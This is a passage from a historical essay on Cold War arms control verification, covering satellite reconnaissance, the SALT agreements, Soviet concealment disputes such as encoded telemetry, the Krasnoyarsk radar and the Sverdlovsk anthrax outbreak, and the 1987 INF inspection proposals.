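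The same estimate confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. American analysts had been about right on those. So the satellites showed that the Soviet Union was much weaker against the United States than Khrushchev had claimed, but not that it was weak in general.

### What the secrecy cost each side

After Sputnik, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Khrushchev encouraged American alarm by announcing in February 1959 that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs. A CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact.

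Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, later told WGBH that he and McNamara had realised by February or March 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favour. McNamara embarrassed the White House when he said so to reporters, because Kennedy had campaigned a few months earlier on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead.

The United States still built a large missile force after the discovery. According to Gresham, General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, was pressing for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times what the country eventually built. A thousand was still far more than four, or even 91. McNamara (1967) said in *Mutual Deterrence* that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about what the Soviet Union planned to build. That March, President Johnson had told an audience in Nashville that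 space photography had shown American guesses to be far off, and that the country had been building things it did not need.

Johnson was describing ignorance of the forces the Soviet Union already had, and McNamara ignorance of what it might build next. By late 1961 Washington knew roughly how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had, so secrecy about existing forces can explain only the American programmes already under way by then. Later decisions rested on what Moscow might build next, which no camera could photograph, and on pressure from Congress and the Air Force. After overestimating Soviet forces, American estimators went on to underestimate them. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* concludes that the forecasts of the 1960s failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,527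 ICBM launchers and 516 missile launchers on submarines, according to a declassified estimate in The Black Vault.

Secrecy had made Khrushchev's tiny force look large, and he had used that impression in his campaign to push the Western powers out of Berlin. Gilpatric publicly dispelled it on 21 October 1961 in a speech to businessmen in Virginia. Time reported that Kennedy and the State Department had approved the text. According to news coverage reprinted by Realtime1960s, Gilpatric said the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to accept the Kremlin's boasts. He added that an enemy who provoked an American nuclear attack would be destroying himself.

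The Soviet Union also lost some of the protection it had gained by hiding its weapons. Soviet officials had warned in 1957 that aerial photographs would help an enemy plan a first strike. During the Berlin crisis, White House advisers considered what a first strike mainly on Soviet long-range forces would look like. It was never carried out, and because reconnaissance had covered only half of the likely missile areas well, nobody could have promised Kennedy that it would destroy every missile. But Khrushchev had few ICBMs, and the United States now knew it. Many historians think this was one of his reasons for sending shorter-range missiles, which he had in quantity, to Cuba in 1962.

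Khrushchev's bluff probably left him worse off than candour would have. It won him a few years of exaggerated respect, and it helped persuade the United States to build the missiles that put him further behind. But the Strategic Air Command would have learned from an honest declaration in 1959 how few targets it had to hit. A weak state risks provoking a rival into arming by hiding its weakness or inviting an attack by revealing it, and Khrushchev had no good way to avoid both.

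### From "unlawful" to tolerated

Western and Soviet-bloc delegates first discussed satellite photography as a way to check agreements at a conference in Geneva in late 1958. Perry notes that two years later a Soviet legal writer, G. Zhukov, argued in a Moscow journal that collecting intelligence by satellite was illegal. In 1962 Soviet delegates tried to get the United Nations to ban it.

By then Khrushchev was changing his mind about satellites. In July 1963, the month of the final test ban talks, he suggested to the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, that they could replace on-site inspection in checking a test ban. The idea had little technical merit, since a camera in orbit could not tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but it mattered politically because he was treating photographs taken over his own country as a legitimate substitute for inspectors. He would hardly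 have done so if he still considered taking them a crime. That autumn Soviet diplomats stopped pressing for the UN ban.

Moscow had several reasons to give way. The Soviet Union had set the precedent itself when Sputnik crossed other countries without their permission. The Stimson Center argues that Eisenhower deliberately accepted that precedent, over the doubts of senior officers, because he expected an open society to gain more than a closed one if both could observe from space. From 1962 the Soviet Union also had its own photographic satellites. Its analysts could learn a great deal from American newspapers, but they needed another source to check whether the reports were accurate.

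Changes in the Soviet missile force may have mattered more. In 1961 a photograph of a launch site was dangerous to the Soviet Union because it had so few sites and they stood in the open. By the late 1960s it had hundreds of missiles in concrete silos and was sending more to sea in submarines. Even an American planner who knew where every silo was had no hope of destroying them all. Photographs had therefore become much less useful for planning an attack, but they were still just as useful for counting missiles. This explanation fits the timing of the 1972 treaty better than it fits Khrushchev's remark in 1963, when his forces were still far behind. His own satellites and his wish to avoid inspectors probably explain the earlier change in his attitude.

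The United States helped by not officially admitting until 1978 that it photographed the Soviet Union from space. American officials wanted to protect their methods, but their silence also spared Soviet leaders from having to object publicly to surveillance they had decided to tolerate.

### Washington gives up inspectors

By 1965 some American arms control officials had concluded that they could check a limit on missile launchers without sending inspectors into the Soviet Union. In October 1967 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, publicly suggested that the United States could avoid the dispute over inspection by relying on "our own unilateral capability". From July 1968 the Johnson administration was privately willing to accept a treaty on those terms, according to Perry. Asking for inspectors nevertheless remained official policy for nearly two more years.

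The Soviet side at one stage hinted informally that it did not entirely rule out inspection, but it later refused any, and nobody seriously raised the matter again in those talks. Perry's paper dates this refusal to 1970 in one passage and to a 1968 Helsinki meeting in another. 1970 is more likely, because the SALT negotiations did not open in Helsinki until November 1969.

Perry found it interesting that the refusal came so soon after the secret American decision to manage without inspectors. He did not claim that Moscow knew of the decision, and it hardly needed to, because Warnke had already described the American fallback position in public. American openness gave Soviet negotiators an advantage in bargaining, apart from any help it gave them in counting weapons. They could read what the United States would settle for, while American negotiators had no comparable source on the Soviet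 position. But if American officials were right about the satellites, they gave up only visits they no longer needed in exchange for a limit on launchers.

### The verification clauses of 1972

In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of ICBM and submarine missile launchers for five years. Both contain three verification clauses, which are identical except for the name of the agreement.

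Under the opening clause, each side uses its own national technical means to check the other's compliance, "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". Neither agreement mentions satellites or defines "national technical means". Soviet negotiators had clearly distinguished such means from espionage, and they gave the U-2 as an example of espionage. Perry points out that they never explained whether they objected to its flying through Soviet airspace or to the detail in its pictures. If they objected to the detail, Moscow might one day have declared a sharper satellite camera illegal too. The American delegation chose not to press them on this.

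The next clause forbids each side to interfere with the other's national technical means, provided they operate lawfully under the clause before it. This was a real concession by the Soviet Union, which had once called reconnaissance satellites unlawful and had been testing a weapon to destroy satellites since 1968.

The remaining clause prohibits "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" by these means. The concealment had to be intentional, so a silo hidden by cloud or ordinary trees did not break the rule. It also had to impede checks on something the agreement covered, so a state could still hide weapons the agreement did not limit. Neither side had to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof in 1972 could continue to do so. But a missile crew that stretched new netting over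 a silo to hide forbidden work would be breaking the agreement.

The exemption was reasonable, because neither country wanted to take the roofs off its shipyards. But to apply it, each side had to know the other's practices in 1972, and the Soviet Union had never published its own. American officials later accused Moscow of exploiting the exemption, in one of several disputes over compliance.

Perry summed up American confidence in the arrangement in three linked assumptions: satellites and other sensors could provide conclusive evidence of a violation, the Soviet Union could not hide an expansion of its forces long enough to upset the military balance, and Soviet leaders would not seriously try to cheat as long as they believed the first two. The third mattered most, because deterrence depended on what Moscow thought American cameras could do. Washington kept those capabilities secret, so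 it was relying on Soviet officials to believe they were good enough to catch cheating. If it did catch a violation, publishing the evidence might show the Soviet Union how to avoid the cameras next time.

### Counting launchers

Satellites could verify some limits much better than others. Missile silos are large, take many months to build and cannot move. Submarines spend time in port, where analysts can count them even if they never saw them under construction. The 1972 freeze therefore applied to launchers. American estimators had made launchers their main measure of Soviet strength by the winter of 1959–60, and they explained in August 1960 that a launcher represents all the fuelling, testing and guidance equipment that a usable missile needs.

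Missile production and storage were harder to monitor from above because factories and warehouses hid the missiles inside. By 1961, American analysts believed that Soviet launchers had spare missiles, which crews could load and fire some hours after the first salvo. The Interim Agreement did not limit how many missiles a country could make or store. It could also do little to limit accuracy or explosive power, because these are difficult to judge from the outside of a missile.

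Perry thought that satellites might be able to check a complete ban on mobile ICBMs but probably not a numerical limit. A photograph of a single launcher would prove a violation of a ban, but under a limit of a hundred, an analyst who had counted ninety could not know whether another fifty were hidden under trees. The United States failed to get the ban it wanted and settled for a unilateral statement that it would consider such missiles inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

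Aerial and satellite photographs could not verify limits on military spending. The Soviet Union proposed cuts in military budgets more than twenty times between 1946 and 1977, but it never published a detailed budget of its own. In 1973 the British diplomat Sir Donald Maitland asked the United Nations who would take seriously a deduction from "an unknown quantity". Dulles had faced the same problem in 1957 with a proposed cut of 10 per cent.

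Satellites also supplied the figures for the talks. SIPRI reports that Soviet negotiators refused to disclose numbers until the two sides had agreed on principles, so the delegates worked largely from American counts of Soviet forces. According to Newhouse's *Cold Dawn*, General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer at the talks, took an American delegate aside and asked him not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet delegation's civilians, who were not supposed to know about them.

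### Missiles with several warheads

The most important weapon the agreement left out was the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. A closed silo looks the same from above whether or not its missile has MIRVs, and Perry described the ability of national technical means to tell the two kinds of missile apart as "nonexistent".

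To check a MIRV ban, inspectors would have had to open missile silos and look under the nose cones. Nixon's order to demand inspection if Moscow proposed a ban therefore made one very unlikely. The United States had asked for inspectors since 1946 because it wanted to see more of the Soviet Union. Now it was ahead in MIRVs and wanted to keep them, and the same request became a convenient way to prevent a ban.

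Washington probably would not have gone through with the inspections. Perry pictured Soviet officers moving from silo to silo, tipping up the nose cones and examining the fittings inside, and did not believe Americans would have allowed it. The CIA had foreseen this problem in 1951, when it advised keeping inspectors away from the details of new weapons.

A ban on flight tests would have been easier to check, because radars and listening posts outside the Soviet Union could follow a missile in flight, and no one would have had to open a silo. Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official, told the Senate in 1970 that no country would risk starting a nuclear war with a missile it had only partly tested. Perry thought this slightly exaggerated, since both countries had put incompletely tested missiles into service before. Even so, a test ban would have made MIRVs slower and riskier to develop.

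In April 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing MIRVs, but tied it to a ban on deploying them that would need on-site inspection. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment that would allow testing and require no inspectors. The United States had been testing MIRVs since 1968, and the Soviet Union had not yet begun. Each government therefore offered terms that protected its own position, and neither would accept the other's. The United States put its first MIRVs into service that June, and the Soviet Union began testing its own in 1973, while the freeze on launchers was still in force.

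## 1973–1985: Soviet concealment and American doubts about compliance

Verification of the 1972 agreements relied on satellites and on a promise not to hide forbidden weapons from them. Over the next thirteen years, many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was exploiting arms agreements that the United States had to keep because reporters and Congress were watching. They were right about one very large radar and, as it later turned out, about biological weapons. Several other charges were doubtful or wrong, and the American record also had flaws.

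### Unilateral statements and the SALT II data base

One of the first disputes was over the meaning of "heavy". The Interim Agreement barred both sides from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation had refused to agree on a definition, so the United States issued its own. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was too big under the American definition. In 1975 Senator Henry Jackson suggested that changes to Soviet missiles clearly violated what the two sides had agreed. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger replied that they violated "our interpretation of our unilateral statement", as Perry records, and that he was not sure this bound the Soviets.

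The Soviet Union had exploited a loophole here, but the American delegation had seen it and signed anyway. In 1976 Fred Iklé, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, indicated that the United States would not settle for ambiguities and unilateral statements again. SALT II, signed in June 1979, came with a long set of agreed statements and common understandings, which both leaders also signed (*1979 SALT II*, 1979).

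SALT II also brought the first Soviet declaration of strategic forces. The United States insisted on an agreed data base instead of relying on American counts again, as in SALT I, and Moscow eventually supplied its own numbers. When the treaty was signed, the Soviet Union declared 2,504 missile launchers and heavy bombers and the United States declared 2,283. Both sides considered the Soviet concession historic, according to SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, another chapter of the 1985 study.

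In a much-repeated story, a Soviet negotiator, usually identified as Vladimir Semenov, told the Americans that they had just repealed four hundred years of Russian history. The story is plausible but thinly sourced. It comes from the American side and is hard to trace to any Soviet record. It seems to go back to *Endgame* (1979), a history of the talks by the journalist Strobe Talbott, who relied heavily on interviews with officials. Ralph Earle, who led the American delegation at the end of the talks, recalled in an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, *Ambassador Ralph Earle, II* (1998), that Semenov usually read from a stack of folded notes, even in private meetings. When Earle once told him that the United States accepted the Soviet wording of a paragraph, Semenov found the right note and read out the reasons why it should. A witty aside would have been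 slightly out of character, although Earle guessed that a fifth of what Semenov said was spontaneous.

The data base gave totals for each category but no locations, and it left out missiles in storage. American intelligence already had similar totals, so the figures were useful mainly because Moscow had now committed itself to them. SIPRI explained that a government would hesitate to declare false figures because its own planners need accurate ones. The government would have to keep two sets of figures, and the other side might notice that the false set did not match its photographs.

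Definitions still leave room for evasion. In the Vienna talks on troop cuts in Europe, NATO and the Warsaw Pact exchanged figures but could not agree on which personnel to count. *Glasnost and Secrecy in the Soviet Military* (Tsypkin, 1990) gives a later example. The Soviet Defence Ministry left the civilian employees of its forces in Germany out of its published troop count, saying they received no military training. In fact, all of them, including the women, had to train.

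Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, still maintained that the Soviets never released data on their weapons and only accepted or rejected Western figures. He was wrong about SALT II, but he gave a good example of why starting totals matter. Suppose Moscow accepts an American estimate that it has 440 launchers for a certain missile, when it really has 800, and the two sides agree to cut the force by half. The Americans expect 220 to remain. Dewey thought 400 would remain, but if Moscow scrapped only the 220 launchers that the Americans expected it to scrap, it would have 580 left.

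### Coded test signals

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as its acceleration and fuel use to engineers on the ground. American antennas on land, ships and satellites picked up these signals, called telemetry, and analysts used them to work out the missile's throw-weight, which SALT II limited. Throw-weight is roughly the weight of warheads and guidance equipment a missile can send towards a target. The readings also helped analysts estimate the missile's accuracy, which the treaty did not limit but which greatly interested military planners.

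The Soviet Union began encoding some of its telemetry in the mid-1970s, after its spies discovered how much American satellites could intercept, and expanded the practice from 1977. Earle recalled that he was instructed to seek a ban on encoding that would impede verification of the treaty. The CIA would have liked a complete ban, because it had spent vast sums on the satellites, but the United States never formally proposed one. The American delegation said that Moscow would not have accepted a complete ban, but SIPRI suspected that the American agencies could not agree among themselves either. One American negotiator insisted that the United States did not encode its telemetry, while another said that many in the armed forces would object to losing the ability to do so.

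The two sides reached a common understanding that left each free to encode its signals but prohibited "deliberate denial of telemetric information" whenever this impeded verification. It did not specify which information was necessary for verification. In 1979 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, promised that the Soviet Union would not encode anything essential to verification. American newspapers later reported that the Soviet Union had encoded all the telemetry from several tests of a new missile, the SS-25.

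This mattered because SALT II allowed each country only one new type of intercontinental missile, and the Soviet Union had already chosen the SS-24. In June 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*, the official news agency Tass insisted that the SS-25 was just a modernised SS-13 and that the changes strictly followed the treaty. The treaty allowed a modernised missile to differ from the old one by up to 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch weight and throw-weight. Satellites could help check the length and diameter, but American analysts needed the telemetry to check the throw-weight to within 5 per cent.

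American diplomats complained to the Standing Consultative Commission, a confidential body set up in SALT I to handle such disputes. Soviet delegates reportedly asked them exactly which data they needed and which they thought were missing. The question was reasonable, but the Americans did not want to answer it because answering would have revealed to Moscow how they analysed telemetry and where their coverage was poor. American as well as Soviet secrecy therefore prevented a settlement.

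SIPRI also doubted that the Soviet Union was using encoding to hide a forbidden missile, because the Americans could easily tell that a signal was in code. The Soviet Union might instead have been protecting ordinary military secrets, retaliating for what it saw as American violations, or encouraging the United States to ratify the treaty. These explanations are possible, but if the reports of complete encoding were correct, the Soviet Union was still breaking Ustinov's promise.

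The United States could have encoded the data from its own missile tests just as easily. But Soviet analysts could also learn about American missiles from open sources, so they would have lost less information than the Americans lost to Soviet encoding.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty let each country build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory and facing outwards, because a large radar in the interior can track incoming warheads and guide interceptors to them. Such radars take years to build, so a country that already had them could put together a nationwide missile defence fairly quickly.

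In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. According to Dewey, it stood 465 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced across some 2,248 miles of Soviet territory. Dewey says construction had gone on for about 18 months before anyone noticed, because American intelligence had no reason to search that area. The satellites monitored known missile and radar test sites much more closely than remote forest.

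The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. In 1985 SIPRI treated this as a possible explanation, though it thought the radar might well be able to serve in missile defence too. The technologies for the two uses were so similar that a photograph could not show what the builders intended. But the radar's position and direction were clear, and they were hard to reconcile with space tracking.

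In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three American congressmen tour the unfinished buildings. They came away doubting that the radar was suitable for directing a missile defence, which was awkward for the Reagan administration because it had said the radar might be. In October 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, admitted that the radar violated the treaty. He said it had taken the country's leaders some time to learn the whole truth. Tsypkin notes that the admission came from civilians, and that the Soviet military command avoided the subject or argued against admitting anything.

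Shevardnadze's excuse may well have been partly true. In a discussion recorded by the National Security Archive, a Soviet participant recalled that even top ambassadors knew nothing of Soviet military doctrine beyond the claim that it was defensive. A diplomat who knows so little can deny a violation in good faith, so the other side has less reason to trust his denial.

Most later accounts conclude that the radar was meant to warn of missiles from submarines in the North Pacific, and that the military put it inland because building in the far north-east would have been slower and more expensive. If so, the Soviet Union broke the treaty to save time and money, then lied about it for six years. The Americans were right that the radar violated the treaty, but probably wrong to think it was preparation for a nationwide defence.

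### Biological weapons and Sverdlovsk

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected another of cheating could consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States, which had renounced such weapons in 1969 and doubted their military value, accepted these terms.

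Soviet leaders evidently valued biological weapons more than American leaders did. In about 1973, soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, they set up Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly made vaccines and drugs. Together with military laboratories, it developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Western governments were suspicious of it but learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

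In early April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals with a military biological laboratory. The Soviet government said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. The KGB took away the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept notes and tissue samples showing that victims had breathed in the bacteria. In 1988 Soviet doctors repeated the government's explanation in the United States, where Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, found it plausible. In 1992 he led a team to the city and found that nearly all the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. By then Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, had admitted that the military was responsible.

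This is strong evidence that a closed society could exploit an agreement that an open one largely kept. Tens of thousands of people kept the secret well enough, at least from foreigners, for about fifteen years, which contradicts an argument that reassured many supporters of arms control. SIPRI wrote that a militarily significant violation would take years, involve people from many professions and be almost impossible to hide, and it ridiculed a scenario in which the Soviet Union hid 500 missiles in sheds around the country. It was probably right about the missiles, which were 25 to 30 metres long and needed warheads, crews and communications. But a fermenter growing anthrax for a weapon looks much like one growing bacteria for a vaccine, and both are indoors.

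American accusations were not always right, however. From 1981 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying a poison called "yellow rain" in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. In 1985 SIPRI thought the evidence had probably been misread, and most scientists who have studied the samples since believe the yellow spots were bee droppings. Shearer listed both yellow rain and the Sverdlovsk deaths among the reasons Americans would insist on full verification. In the early 1980s, outsiders could not easily tell that the accusation about Sverdlovsk was sound and the one about yellow rain was not.

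### Soviet disbelief

Soviet officials also had trouble believing that the United States had given up biological weapons. President Nixon had publicly renounced them, the country had destroyed its stocks, and reporters had visited the former weapons plants. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoirs that he and his colleagues had believed none of it and assumed that the Americans had hidden the programme better. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no programme at any of them.

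Alibek's account needs some caution, because people making illegal weapons had an obvious reason to say that the other side was making them too, and his memoirs do not establish what Brezhnev thought. But American agencies had given Soviet officials some grounds for suspicion. In 1975 investigators discovered that CIA researchers had kept samples of toxins that Nixon had ordered the government to destroy. Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat who had worked on SALT I, later wrote that the FBI had used double agents to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons work. If he was right, the FBI was contradicting the government's truthful public statements, and Soviet intelligence officers were inclined to trust secrets they thought they had stolen.

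So the "major advantage" that Newhouse saw in a closed society was smaller than it looked. Soviet officials could read almost everything the United States published about its biological programme, but they had grown up in a country where published accounts were often false, and they distrusted American ones for that reason.

### The claim that open societies have to comply

Shearer thought it nearly impossible for the United States to secretly develop and deploy a weapon in violation of a treaty. Congress would have to approve the money, and a secret, illegal programme would have practically no chance of getting it. He therefore found it entirely understandable that Moscow had not wanted strong verification measures for both sides. Dewey agreed that the open and adversarial American political system forces Washington to comply.

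The case of the CIA toxins partly supports this. A few researchers disobeyed the president, and it took about five years for anyone to find out. But a Senate committee then questioned the officials responsible in televised hearings. No Soviet legislature did anything similar about Sverdlovsk. The amounts of toxin were also tiny compared with what Biopreparat could make.

From 1973, Soviet delegates also objected to the shelters that American crews put over Minuteman silos during construction, because the shelters blocked the view from above. The Americans said they needed the shelters to keep out the weather, but after several years they made them smaller. The consultative commission handled this kind of dispute well. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, described its work to senators at a 1979 hearing (U.S. Senate, 1979). He gave them one public statement and one classified one, so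 even in the United States voters could not see everything the government knew about compliance.

An open society can also publicly stop observing an agreement. Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Senate never approved the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Reagan said in 1982 that he would do nothing to undercut the SALT agreements if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer base decisions about its forces on the SALT limits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists encoded telemetry and too many missiles and bombers among the Soviet violations he cited. That November the United States exceeded a SALT II limit by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles. The move was public, so nobody had to detect it. In the American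 Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Evgeny Velikhov, 1986* (1986), an American interviewer asked the Soviet physicist what he thought of it.

In October 1985 the Reagan administration also announced a new reading of the ABM Treaty that would allow it to test space-based defences that most people had thought illegal. In this case Congress did hold the government to the treaty. Senators examined the negotiating record and disputed the new reading, and in 1987 Congress restricted funding for such tests. But Congress acted because many of its members valued the treaty, and a Congress that disliked it could have funded the tests.

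Openness therefore made it difficult for the United States to cheat in secret, but it did not guarantee compliance. SIPRI gave an older example, the Rush–Bagot agreement of 1817, which allows the United States and Canada only a few small warships on the Great Lakes, each with a single 18-pound cannon. Both countries have violated it repeatedly, and many of the violations were militarily significant by the standards of the time. Both have a free press and an elected legislature, but nobody has had much reason to object because neither country fears an attack across the lakes.

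The Soviet Union could not violate agreements at will. American analysts discovered the SS-19, the SS-25 and the Krasnoyarsk radar well before any Soviet official admitted that something was wrong. Scientific American's *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement* (1979) had argued that American surveillance could detect any attempt to gain a significant military advantage by violating the treaty. This proved fairly accurate for missiles and large radars. Secrecy helped Moscow most with small or indoor activities, and in disputes over what a visible object was for.

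### What a democracy does after it detects a violation

In January 1961 Fred Iklé, then at Rand, published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. While most writers on arms control were discussing how to detect violations, Iklé argued that a government tempted to cheat would care less about being caught than about how its victim would respond, and that a democracy might do little. The evidence would probably be disputable. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the treaty would be reluctant to declare that it had failed, voters might not want to pay for the weapons needed to restore the balance, and any international indignation might be short-lived.

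Perry took a similar view in 1977, writing that ambiguity "clogs the decision processes in a democracy" and that a rapid arms build-up is very hard to justify on doubtful evidence. A new weapon takes years to develop and deploy. A violator caught late in that process may benefit almost as much as if it had finished undetected.

American administrations reacted very differently to similar evidence. In February 1978 the Carter administration sent the Senate a summary of alleged Soviet violations of SALT I. The summary was meant to calm critics' fears, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*. In January 1984 the Reagan administration sent Congress a list of alleged violations, the same week the president gave a conciliatory speech calling for new negotiations. SIPRI thought that mid-level intelligence officials tended to pass on the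 evidence their superiors expected. In the 1970s this had favoured the view that Moscow was complying, and under Reagan the view that it was not.

Some critics went further and argued that Soviet leaders exploited this reluctance by keeping each violation just ambiguous enough for Washington to excuse it. SIPRI answered that these critics were really attacking arms control itself, since better satellites will not help if detection does not deter cheating. That fairly describes some of these critics' motives, but it does not answer Iklé's question, because a perfectly verifiable treaty can still fail if nobody is prepared to act on a violation.

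Dewey complained that Moscow had suffered almost no political or military penalty for its violations, while Western trade and loan offers had continued. He cited a 1986 Gallup poll in which 81 per cent of American respondents thought the Soviet Union had not lived up to SALT II. But this suspicion did not produce agreement on how to respond. When Reagan abandoned the SALT II limits, many in Congress and most NATO allies objected, because the Soviet Union had active missile production lines and might have been able to expand its arsenal faster than the United States.

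The response to Krasnoyarsk was more effective. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union dismantled the radar. By the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev wanted such a treaty, and in September 1989 his government agreed to take the radar down. Earlier American threats had achieved little when Soviet leaders cared less about losing the next agreement.

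The Americans had even less information about Sverdlovsk. In March 1980 the State Department asked Moscow to explain the anthrax outbreak there, and Moscow blamed infected meat. The Biological Weapons Convention gave the United States no way to check this explanation.

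## 1986–2021: Soviet acceptance of inspectors, American second thoughts and the Open Skies Treaty

In 1985 American officials had no lawful way to look inside a Soviet missile factory, but by the summer of 1988 American inspectors were living beside one. The Soviet Union had dropped its four-decade objection to on-site inspection. The United States then had to decide how many Soviet inspectors to admit in return, which it had seldom needed to do while Moscow was refusing inspections.

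### Gorbachev and military secrecy

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. According to the National Security Archive (2019), he hoped to sign a treaty halving long-range nuclear weapons in 1988, before Ronald Reagan left office. The US Senate was unlikely to approve the treaty without strict verification, so Gorbachev risked losing the treaty if he refused inspectors.

Gorbachev also had less to hide than Khrushchev, because the Soviet Union now had so many missiles that inspectors' reports could not make an American first strike safe. Coe and Vaynman, who use this period to test their formal model of monitoring, cite memoirs and Politburo accounts to show that the political leaders had stopped believing the armed forces' case for secrecy. The leaders had concluded that the generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, and that inspectors might embarrass the military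 but would hardly change the balance of power. Memoirs by Gorbachev's allies are not neutral about the generals, but they help explain why the leaders overruled them.

Tsypkin adds an ideological reason. Older party officials had believed that a struggle between socialism and capitalism was unavoidable and that socialism would win, and they saw nothing wrong with deceiving the other side. Gorbachev and his advisers doubted both beliefs. They also thought secrecy was holding back the economy and making the country look more threatening than it was.

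The Soviet Union was still a closed society in most respects when it let the inspectors in. In 1990 the General Staff's censors could still punish newspapers for publishing military secrets, and no law defined a military secret. The defence budget that Moscow published in 1989 left out the military training of teenagers and student reserve officers, and probably the command bunkers built for nuclear war. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, talked about transparency while his officers warned of Western espionage. Tsypkin concluded that Washington could not be sure of Soviet compliance until the Soviet public had a right to know about such military matters. Gorbachev's agreements went ahead without that right, because inspectors could check particular weapons even if Soviet newspapers were not free to write about them.

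### Soldiers and seismographs, 1986

The Soviet Union made its first important concession on military exercises. In September 1986 the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 European countries adopted the Stockholm Document, which was meant to make it harder to disguise an invasion as an exercise. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency* explains that a state planning an exercise with more than 17,000 troops had to announce it 42 days ahead and invite the others to watch. A state could also demand an inspection, which the host could not refuse, and send four officers to carry it out. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, went to Stockholm to announce that his country would accept inspectors.

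States demanded only five of these inspections in 1987, partly because the agreement limited their number. The United States made one, sending four officers to watch a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The officers would have learned little about Soviet weapons, but the Soviet Union had agreed to admit foreign officers to its territory at short notice and to give up any veto, which it had refused to do throughout the test ban talks.

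Soviet scientists had already made a similar concession on nuclear testing. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed to set up seismic stations near the Soviet and American test sites. By July American scientists were recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the main Soviet site, whereas in 1963 Khrushchev had offered three unmanned seismic stations.

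The Soviet Union limited what the Americans could record at the stations. It had suspended its tests in August 1985, and when it resumed them in February 1987, it had the Americans switch off their instruments during the explosions. The Reagan administration was unenthusiastic about the project because it wanted to go on testing, and the scientists were trying to show that a ban could be verified. In 1986 it offered the Soviet scientists visas only if they would also watch an American test, and they declined.

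### The American demand of March 1987

The largest change came in the talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union had begun deploying a new missile of this type, the SS-20, which threatened Western Europe and much of Asia. NATO decided in 1979 to deploy comparable American missiles while trying to negotiate limits, and in 1981 Reagan proposed that both countries give up all such missiles.

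Satellites alone could not verify a deal. The SS-20 missile travelled on a large truck and could move at night, so a photograph of an empty garage proved nothing. In the first round of talks, which ended in 1983, the United States therefore wanted to inspect almost any missile-related site at any time. Moscow replied that the inspectors would study the strengths and weaknesses of Soviet weapons.

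Gorbachev took a different position when he met Reagan in Reykjavik in October 1986. Secretary of State George Shultz recalled that the two leaders tried to outdo each other on verification, and that Gorbachev pounded the table. NTI records that the Soviet side accepted intrusive inspection in principle. In February 1987 the Politburo agreed to settle INF separately from long-range weapons and missile defence. Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser to Gorbachev, had argued for this the day before. He thought the Iran–Contra scandal had weakened Reagan and that only a major Soviet initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan's term ended.

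On 12 March the United States presented its verification plan. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* called it probably the most sweeping ever put forward in arms talks. Each country would tell the other how many missiles it had, where they were and what they looked like; the Americans had never seen an SS-20. Each side would station about 200 inspectors at six to 14 sites where the other made, assembled, stored or maintained the missiles. Each could also demand to see any other site it suspected, and the host would have no right to refuse.

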